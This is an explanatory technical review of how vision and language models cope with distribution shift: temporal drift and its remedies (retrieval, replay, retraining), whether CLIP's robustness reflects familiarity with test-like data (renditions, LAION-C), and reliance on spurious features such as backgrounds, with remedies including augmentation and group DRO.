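The newest models beat the oldest by 30 points on the harder subset but by only 11 on the full set. Luo and colleagues built the harder subset from images that one of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models matched poorly with their concepts. This probably understated the oldest models' performance, so the full set gives the fairer comparison. From 2024 to 2025, recognition fell in five of the seven categories. Models released in different years differ in design as well as in the age of their data, so even the 11-point gain can't be credited to newer photographs alone.

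### Retrieving current documents

The quickest way to handle a changed fact is retrieval, which means giving the model an up-to-date document along with the question. In the German study, retrieval raised the share of correct outcomes on newly changed laws by 43 percentage points for ChatGPT-5.1 and by about 60 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, without retraining.

Maintaining the documents takes work. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions of its laws, so Prior and colleagues relied on a private website. Accuracy also fell substantially when they removed the date filter for some of the questions. If the search engine finds a relevant paragraph from the wrong year, the model may be no more accurate than it would be from memory alone.

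Changes to a document collection over time need not do much harm. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) searched ten collections of code and documentation for answers to 203 programmers' questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building software with language models. They compared versions of the collections from October 2024 and October 2025. Between those dates, LangChain's own collection shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628. The 2025 collections still supported complete answers to 202 of the 203 questions, because much of the same information was now available in related projects.

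The search systems ranked in roughly the same order in both years. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 when systems were ranked by how many of the relevant documents they found, and 0.69 when they were ranked by how many of the necessary facts those documents covered. Most systems scored slightly lower on the newer documents.

Searching only LangChain's own documents might have shown a bigger change. Kuissi and colleagues also checked whether the newer documents supported the original answers, not whether those answers were still good advice. The documents could contain plenty of support for a method that has gone out of use.

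### Continued training and replacement

Retrieval can supply a new fact, but it helps less when a model must handle thousands of new words or a new kind of photograph. In those cases, a developer can continue training the model on newer data. The main danger is forgetting, because training on new data alone gradually erases what the model learned from older data. Developers counter this by mixing older data into each update, a method called replay.

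In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested how language models with 3 billion parameters perform as the web changes, using 114 snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model on the first snapshot, then updated it with each later one in turn. Without replay (training again on older data), the model did well on current text but forgot much of the older text within a few years.

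When the newest snapshot and each replayed older one got equal shares of an update, the newest made up less than 1% of the last update, and the model learned too little from it. Reserving half of each update for the newest snapshot and dividing the rest equally among the older ones worked better. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, a model trained this way performed nearly as well on text from every period as a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years.

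The updated model used 440 billion tokens in total, and the seven retrained models together used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many. But the last retrained model used only 220 billion, so a developer who wants just one up-to-date model would use fewer tokens by training it from scratch.

Replaying old text improved predictions for mathematics and for the documentation of NumPy, a long-established programming library. But it made them worse for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions, and for PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. Old text about a fast-changing subject can teach a model things that are no longer true.

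Garg and colleagues found that continuing to train image-text models while replaying all the old data worked about as well as retraining them from scratch each time, and took 2.7 times less computing. But the developer has to keep the old data, which can be expensive and which data-retention rules can forbid.

Small, frequent updates can help a model predict new words, though they improve its overall loss less. Lazaridou and colleagues trained their outdated model for a few steps on each new batch of news as it arrived. Its perplexity fell from 110 to 66 on newly common words, but only from 22.45 to 22.17 on all words, which closed about a fifth of the gap with the up-to-date model.

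Replacing a model completely takes the most computation of any option. Garg and colleagues cite one large CLIP-type model that took 240,000 GPU-hours to train, or about a month on 400 GPUs. But replacement lets the developer change the design and reconsider how much old data to include.

Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all available years with models trained on only the last five. The models trained on the last five years usually predicted the following year's text better for general web pages and medical abstracts, but there was no clear difference for scientific papers on arXiv. Testing both models on the most recent year identified the better one 97% of the time. For web pages, testing on five-year-old text did so only 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

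Recent data can be particularly worthwhile when experts have to label it. In one experiment, a Llama model learned to identify the type of weakness behind a reported software vulnerability. Training on examples from only the latest year, rather than the same number from all earlier years, raised accuracy on the following year's reports by an average of 2.6 points.

The best update schedule depends on how suddenly the subject changes. When language or photographs change gradually, a developer can wait until the loss in performance justifies the cost of an update, or until a monitor detects drift. A new law can make a model's answer wrong overnight. Retrieval can correct that answer as soon as someone adds the new text to the database, whereas even monthly retraining could leave it wrong for weeks.

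## Does training on web-scale data make models robust, or only make the tests familiar?

Training on web-scale data does some of each. Models trained on web images recognise drawings and paintings well largely because their training data contain so many of them. But the strongest models also handle strange artificial distortions that probably weren't in that data, sometimes better than people do.

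### CLIP's results in 2021

Before CLIP, years of work on robustness had done little for accuracy on natural shifts beyond what higher ordinary accuracy would predict. In 2021 OpenAI compared a large CLIP model with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP worked only from the names of the classes, without training on ImageNet's labels. The two models scored the same on ImageNet's own test images, but CLIP did better on all five shifted versions:

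| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

ImageNet-A exaggerates CLIP's advantage over ResNet-101 because it contains only photographs that a model similar to ResNet-101 got wrong. CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet partly because ImageNet-R has 200 classes to choose from instead of 1,000. ImageNetV2 gives a fairer comparison because it has ordinary photographs and all 1,000 classes. CLIP's accuracy was 6 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while ResNet-101's was 12 points lower.

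In its 2021 announcement of CLIP, OpenAI compared ordinary classifiers to a student who has studied only the questions on past exams. To test this, it fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted datasets did not improve. Much of what a model learns from ImageNet's labels therefore seems useful only on ImageNet.

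The announcement also contained evidence that CLIP may have done well on some tests because its training data included similar images. OpenAI wrote that CLIP generalised poorly to images its training data did not cover. CLIP could read text in many kinds of image, but it identified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. Handwritten digits are simpler than photographs, so CLIP probably did badly because its training data contained few images like them.

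### Testing the explanations

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness:

- the number of training images (400 million)
- the kinds of image in the training data
- the use of captions during training
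- the use of written prompts when classifying
- the contrastive loss, CLIP's training on matching and mismatched pairs

Sheer size was already an unlikely cause, since training on only part of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on this text, using CLIP's method, and another of the same design on the class labels. Both followed roughly the same line relating ordinary to shifted accuracy, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

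The researchers then tried the reverse, training on varied images with almost no language. They trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images to match two altered copies of the same image, which requires no text. To turn it into a classifier, they used the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust.

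Some prompt changes appeared to improve robustness only because they made the model less accurate. Suppose a model scores 80% on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNetV2, exactly on the trend line, and we replace a fifth of its answers with random guesses. Its scores fall to about 64% and 54.9%. A model on the trend line that scores 64% on ImageNet would score 50.8% on ImageNetV2, so effective robustness has risen from zero to about 4 points. In over a hundred experiments with prompts, Fang and colleagues found no gain beyond this effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet's images alone didn't help much either.

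That left the kinds of image in the training data. Captions still mattered indirectly, because they let OpenAI use a huge variety of web images without paying anyone to label them consistently.

The evidence that captions do not make models more robust is weaker than the evidence that varied images do. The model trained on ImageNet's captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, far below OpenAI's best model. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found no effective robustness in models trained on these captions, but the captions are a poor test of what language can do. For example, one photograph of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER", and its description says that someone's mother has left the building. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes a rival view, that image-text training makes models more robust than image-only training if the dataset is large and the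 captions are descriptive and consistent.

Network design may also affect robustness. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) replaced CLIP's transformers with Mamba, a design that processes its input in sequence while updating a running memory. All the models were trained on the same 12 million image-caption pairs. Over five variants of ImageNet, the better of two Mamba models averaged 35.2% and the best transformer 33.2%. The other Mamba model also beat the best transformer on average, but nearly all of its advantage came from ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside ImageNet's classes.

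### CLIP without drawings

Fang and colleagues did not establish what about the training data made CLIP robust. Varied photographs might have taught it to recognise objects in any style, or the web data might have included the styles in the tests. A CLIP model trained only on photographs should still be good at recognising drawings under the first explanation, but not under the second.

An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well. But a sketch of a dog can help a model recognise a sketch of a cat without being a copy of it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions remained in the earlier study's training data.

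They set out to remove all of them, starting with the roughly 200 million images left in the LAION-400M web collection after the removal of near-duplicates. One researcher labelled 19,000 of these by hand. An image counted as natural if it kept fine textures, as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, and as ambiguous if it mixed the two or fitted neither. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images, then used the classifiers to sort the whole collection. They made the classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the validation images accepted as natural were natural, and about 98% of those accepted as renditions were renditions.

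This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The remaining 127 million or so were too uncertain to use. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned the test sets in the same way, which cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to about 16,000.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. These are the average accuracies on the cleaned tests, five of natural images and seven of renditions:

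| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Accuracy on renditions was 39.6% after training on the random sample and 17.8% after training only on natural images, a relative drop of 55%. The drop was about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more natural images would probably not close the gap.

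Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not check whether their filter also changed which objects appeared in the training data. If it had removed most pictures of teapots, for example, the model would be bad at recognising drawn teapots for a reason unrelated to style. But accuracy rose slightly on the tests of natural images, which cover mostly the same objects as the tests of renditions. The loss also doesn't seem to come from discarding the ambiguous images, because the two mixtures excluded them too and did as well on renditions as the random sample.

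The filter also made mistakes that could have the opposite effect. On a separate set of labelled images, only 95% of those it accepted as natural were natural. LAION-Natural may therefore contain nearly 3 million images that aren't natural, some of them renditions, and training without them might have lowered accuracy further.

The model trained on natural images still recognised some renditions. Its 17.8% accuracy reflects generalisation from photographs to drawings, since guessing would score at most 0.5% on any of these tests. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings.

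Drawings in the training data can't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On the photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural were about as robust as those trained on the unfiltered collection. Familiarity could still contribute, since web photographs may include many of the unusual viewpoints and backgrounds found in ObjectNet. Testing that would require a filter for viewpoints and backgrounds, which would be harder to define than a filter for drawings.

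### Making an unfamiliar test

Familiarity could also affect tests that use artificial corruptions. Web collections already contain plenty of blurred and heavily compressed images like those in ImageNet-C. Li therefore designed LAION-C around six distortions that should be rare on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
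- Vertical lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 shapes, such as circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter and darker.

Each distortion has five strengths. The images come from ImageNet, but Li grouped 285 of its classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "chair", so that people could take the same test. Each broad class has 273 photographs, which gives about 131,000 distorted images in total.

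Li gives three arguments that these images are less familiar to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C:

1. A search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms easily found similar images.
2. Models do much worse on LAION-C, even when ImageNet-C has the same 16 classes.
3. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and spread of two sets of image features, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, but about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

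The search shows that ImageNet-C is familiar, but it doesn't show that LAION-C is unfamiliar, because photo mosaics and "glitch art" are established styles and the web probably contains some examples of both. The second argument relies on difficulty, which doesn't establish unfamiliarity. Li adjusted the distortion strengths so that either people or a standard vision transformer would be reduced to guessing at the highest level, which guarantees some low scores. The FID is better evidence because it compares the images directly, though a stronger distortion could increase the distance even if it weren't new.

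It is also unclear how much familiarity with corruptions helps. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had high effective robustness on natural shifts but no advantage over standard ImageNet models on ImageNet-C, which tests corruptions such as blur and noise. If ordinary web images had prepared CLIP for these corruptions as well as they prepared it for drawings, it should have had an advantage. Blurred images may be too rare in the web data to help much, or ImageNet may contain enough of them to give models trained on it the same benefit.

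A model could also fail on LAION-C because the distortion has destroyed the information it needs. To check, Li fine-tuned a large CLIP-based transformer on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions:

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
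| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Most of the images therefore contain enough information to classify them. The strongest stickers may be an exception. They cover about 92% of the object on average, and the fine-tuned model got only 14.3% of those images right, where guessing would give about 6%. (Li's results for each strength don't quite fit the averages for stickers and shapes, so the figures for those two distortions are less certain.)

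### People and models on LAION-C

Li tested 58 vision models, along with the chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people also classified a total of 11,400 images in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons. The table compares them with an older type of network (ResNet-50), a large vision transformer (EVA-G) and GPT-4o:

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Average person | Best person |
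|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 19.9% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

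The best models were about level with the best people on the first three distortions and far ahead on the last three. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because each participant seems to have seen only two of the distortions, so Li was comparing the best of 58 models with the best of about six people. People might also have done better with more time. But EVA-G beat the average person by 24 to 47 points on the last three distortions, which is too much for these details to explain.

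The models did not succeed by seeing as people do. Li measured how often a model and a person were both right or both wrong about the same image, using a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of images. If they agree on 64%, κ is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A κ of 1 would mean they always fail on the same images. The highest values in Li's study were only a little above 0.4.

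One likely difference is that models use the background. When stickers cover almost all of a boat, a model may still classify it correctly from patches of water at the edges. That counts as robustness on LAION-C, but relying on the water would cause an error if the boat were on a trailer. Li also suggests that some models handle hidden regions well because their developers trained them to fill in missing parts of images, in which case the stickers and shapes were not entirely new to them.

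### How much is familiarity?

The two studies are compatible. Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that exposure accounts for more than half of one CLIP model's accuracy on renditions, and Li shows that strong models can handle distortions for which their training data probably gave them little direct preparation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a relatively small architecture on at most 57 million images, while many of Li's best models were larger and had trained on far more.

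Li's results don't show that web data caused the success, because the models differ in many other ways. Two of the vision transformers scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ordinary ImageNet images. On LAION-C, the first, trained on LAION's web images using CLIP's method, scored 36.4%, while the second, trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 47.1%. The second divides images into smaller patches, which may have helped, but web-scale training did not guarantee a better score. A much larger transformer trained on LAION's images scored 57.3%. A controlled experiment would compare two models of the same design on LAION-C, one trained on web images and the other on a narrower set.

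High scores on LAION-C may also say little about failures in use. No camera produces a mosaic of unrelated photographs, and even for ordinary corruptions the link with robustness to new photographs was weak. Even two artificial tests can disagree. Across 40 models, the rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that the two tests put about one pair of models in six in the opposite order. (Kendall's measure is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.)

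For many users, it doesn't matter whether a model is robust or merely familiar with the test. Someone searching a collection of cartoons benefits from a model trained on millions of cartoons. The distinction matters when the images are rare on the web, such as scans from a new type of medical device or pictures from inside a particular factory. Good scores on drawings and ordinary photographs are weak evidence of how a model will perform on such images. A developer may not need a huge number of new examples, though, since a model trained on a broad range of photographs needed relatively few renditions to recognise them well.

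Outsiders can estimate how closely a test resembles a model's training data only if they can search that data. LAION is public, but the training data for CLIP, GPT-4o and Gemini is not. LAION-C's images and code have been public since 2025. Li asks developers not to train on them except for analysis, but nobody outside the companies can check whether newer chat models were trained on them, even by accident. A high score from one of these models would therefore be harder to interpret than the scores in Li's study.

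### From CLIP to vision-language models

Many VLMs take their image encoder from CLIP or a similar model, so they might inherit its robustness. *VLM Robustness*, a set of unpublished working notes, compares more than 60 VLMs with more than 60 image encoders on ImageNet and its shifted versions. Each question had five answer choices, and the wrong ones were similar in meaning to the right one. On a plot of shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the VLMs fell along a different line from the encoders. On average, the VLMs lost less accuracy under shift than the encoders did.

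According to the notes, the encoder is the main influence on how robust a VLM is. VLMs built on SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, were more robust than those built on CLIP. VLMs whose encoder was first trained separately on web images were also more robust than those whose vision component was trained only jointly with the language model. This fits the earlier finding that when noise, blur and snow reduce a VLM's accuracy, most of the loss occurs in the encoder.

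It is less clear why VLMs would be more robust than encoders alone. Changing the prompt, the language model or the image resolution left VLMs on the same line, even when it changed their accuracy. Exposure to more data doesn't seem to explain it either, because training CLIP on the VLMs' instruction data did not give it the same advantage. One hypothesis in the notes is that a question directs the model towards the features that matter for the answer. The notes include few numerical scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

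On LAION-C, the chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 54.1% and 50.2%, below the 67.5% of EVA-G, one of the best vision models. Both chat models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI and Google have not published details of the models' image encoders, so we can't tell from these scores whether the weakness lay in the encoder or in how the language model used its output.

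## Why do models rely on features that fail elsewhere, and can training prevent it?

Training strengthens whatever features predict the right answer in the training data, including spurious ones that don't predict it elsewhere. Developers can often prevent a model from relying on a spurious feature if they know which feature will fail and have some examples where it does. Methods meant to protect against unknown shifts have been much less successful, and in careful comparisons ordinary training has usually done about as well.

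### A bird's shape and its background

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds using two features. The bird's shape indicates the right answer 90% of the time everywhere. The background does so 95% of the time in the training photographs, where most waterbirds are on water, but only 50% of the time in use. If the two features go wrong independently, 1,000 photographs divide up like this:

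| What the features indicate | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 855 | 450 |
| Only the background is right | 95 | 50 |
| Only the shape is right | 45 | 450 |
| Both are wrong | 5 | 50 |

Which feature the classifier follows matters only when the features disagree. In training, following the background in those cases gives 950 right answers and following the shape gives 900, so minimising the average training error produces a classifier that follows the background. That classifier would also score higher on a test set from the same source, with 95% against 90%. In use, it gets only 500 right, while a classifier that follows the shape would still get 900.

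The classifier's confidence would give little warning. If it had learned the training probabilities perfectly, its confidence would be 99% when the features agreed, but it would be right 90% of the time in use. When they disagreed, it would predict the class suggested by the background with 68% confidence and be right 10% of the time.

Medical images contain similar cues. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer well in the training images. A model helping with diagnosis would usually receive images taken before anyone had marked the lesions.

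### Networks with equal test scores

A model can also learn to rely on a spurious feature that is no more accurate in training than the intended one. If the background, like the shape, were right only 90% of the time in training, classifiers that followed either one would have equal test scores. The network's random initial weights could determine which classifier a developer gets. In use, the one that followed the background would score 50% and the one that followed the shape would score 90%. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The training procedure can produce many models with equally good test scores, and nothing in it selects the ones that will work elsewhere.

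The table gives the average accuracy of 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which differed only in their random seed, and of 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The standard deviation between copies is in brackets. The corruptions are the strongest in ImageNet-C.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
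| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Two copies of ResNet-50 would typically differ by about 0.1 points on ordinary images and by nearly 3 on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images did not predict its score under a given corruption, so a developer would have to test each copy on that corruption.

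But the random seed explains only a small part of the loss. The average copy lost 56 points on pixelated images, and a better seed would have recovered only a few of them. On ObjectNet, all the copies did almost equally badly.

Even small differences between copies of a model can matter in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUC scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from the new camera could not fully explain the difference. The probabilities given by two of the copies were about equally accurate on the four familiar camera types, but their accuracy differed markedly on the new one. A hospital that checked one copy and installed another could get a model with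 different errors.

### How much does CLIP rely on backgrounds?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested whether CLIP makes the mistake in the bird example. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for recording wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they called the background on which one CLIP model was most accurate "easy" and the one on which it was least accurate "hard". They kept the 45 animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points. For example, the model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% of those on grass.

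They called the resulting benchmark CounterAnimal. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
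| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. Among models with similar accuracy on the easy group, the ImageNet models' advantage is 5 points in one case and 2 in the other. Some of that advantage probably comes from choosing the groups by CLIP's errors, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage, just as ImageNet-A does to models like ResNet-50.

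The easy and hard photographs can also differ in ways other than background. CLIP's accuracy on vultures fell from 88% against the sky to 42% in trees, but the drop could come from the change of pose, since vultures in the sky are usually flying with their wings spread and those in trees are usually perched.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, re-examined the benchmark using a CLIP model that misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. They blocked groups of similar image patches one at a time and measured how much each group contributed to the wrong answer. They attributed an error to the background if the important patches lay mostly outside the animal. Only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones met this test. By this count, the background accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two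 error rates. In about 60% of all the errors, the model relied on the animal but confused it with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

This method probably understates the effect of backgrounds. Snow may help a model tell a polar bear from a brown bear. On grass, the model could confuse the two while focusing on the animal, and the method would attribute the error to the animals' similarity rather than to the missing snow.

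Removing the background from both groups avoids this problem. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animals, placed them on grey and enlarged them. This reduced CLIP's drop between the easy and hard groups from 15.0 points to 8.5. Backgrounds therefore seem to explain less than half of the drop, and even that may be an overestimate, because enlarging the animals also made their sizes more similar. When they instead marked the animal but left the background visible, the drop shrank only from 17.0 points to 15.2.

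To test other possible causes, Agarwal and colleagues made a benchmark called COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an AI image editor to give each object 20 new backgrounds. A CLIP model's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, though it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited images could account for part of this. Further edits to these images cut the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 52% to 26% when they changed the viewpoint and to 25% when they changed the object's size, but mirroring the images had no effect. Changing the size also raised the share of errors attributed to the background from 16% to 34%, so a model may depend more on the surroundings when it can't see the object well.

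The clearest evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land, so the birds' poses should be similar on both. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88% of waterbirds on water and 70% on land. *SwordBench* (2026) still describes CounterAnimal as showing that CLIP relies partly on backgrounds, which is accurate, but the size of CounterAnimal's accuracy drop doesn't measure how much CLIP relies on them.

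### Data augmentation

The simplest way to weaken a spurious feature is to alter the training images so that it no longer predicts the answer. This is data augmentation. The developer minimises

average of loss(f(T(x)), y)

where f is the model, x is an image, y is its label and T is a random alteration such as cropping, blurring or changing the colours. The method assumes that T leaves the right answer unchanged and disrupts the feature that would have failed in use.

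In the bird example, a developer could paste a share q of the training birds onto random backgrounds. The background would then be right in

(1 − q) × 95% + q × 50%

of the training images. This falls below the shape's 90% when q exceeds one ninth, and from then on minimising the average error leads to the shape. A fairly small share of altered images can therefore be enough, if the developer has identified the right feature to disrupt.

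*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes data augmentation as removing features, and says it works if the developer is lucky enough to remove those that change between domains. Augmentation can also remove useful features. Random colour changes may help a model recognise cars at dusk but would harm one that judges whether fruit is ripe.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that an augmentation reduces errors most when it resembles the test corruption. Several well-known methods did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. This fits the earlier finding that training on distorted images helped with drawings but not with French shopfronts. For a developer who expects fog, training on realistic fog is safer than relying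 on blur and noise.

### More varied data

Collecting new photographs can have the same effect as pasting in new backgrounds. By the same calculation, the bird classifier would switch to using shape once more than a ninth of its training images came from places where the background was uninformative. Real photographs also include changes the developer didn't think of, such as different poses.

More images from the same kind of source may not help much. If most web pictures of polar bears show snow, most of those in a larger sample of the web will too. Increasing CLIP's training data from LAION's 400 million image-text pairs to 2 billion reduced the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal only from 20.9 points to 20.0 for ViT-B/16, and from 17.6 to 16.0 for the larger ViT-L/14.

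Wang and colleagues found smaller drops in models trained on more carefully filtered data. A ViT-B/16 trained on a dataset called DFN fell from 85.0% accuracy on the easy photographs to 70.6% on the hard ones. But OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 had almost the same accuracies, 85.4% and 70.3%. In this case, the filtering seems to have made the smaller model more accurate in general without making it less dependent on backgrounds.

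If a developer knows the new domain, the best data usually come from that domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who wants to classify cartoons could collect a small labelled set of them, which would be easier than designing a method that generalises from photographs to cartoons.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

When a developer knows the spurious feature but has few examples in which it fails, training can give those examples more weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

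minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

In the bird example, a classifier that relies on the background gets every bird wrong in the groups where the background is misleading. One that relies on shape is right 90% of the time in every group, so group DRO would favor it.

Sagawa and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for this:

1. Give each group a weight, starting with equal weights.
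2. Measure the loss on an example from one group.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 2.0 and 0.1, and η is 0.1, then after one update for each group the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45. The harder group keeps gaining weight until the model improves on it.

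They tested the method on three datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and only 56 of them show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the model has to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" usually go with a contradiction. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy:

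| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Sampling the groups equally, a simpler method than group DRO, produced most of the gain on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, equal sampling slightly reduced performance on the worst group, and only group DRO improved it.

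Group DRO can fail with large networks because they can memorise their training data. A network that has memorised all 56 training images of waterbirds on land has almost no training loss on them, so group DRO has little left to correct, even if the network still gets new images wrong. With standard settings, group DRO left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues got their good results by stopping training early or strongly penalising large parameters, both of which prevent memorisation.

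Group DRO guards against changes in how common the groups are. If a model's true accuracy is at least 91% in each of the four Waterbirds groups, it will be at least 91% on any mixture of them. This guarantee doesn't cover groups missing from the training data, so a detector trained on day and night groups could still fail in fog.

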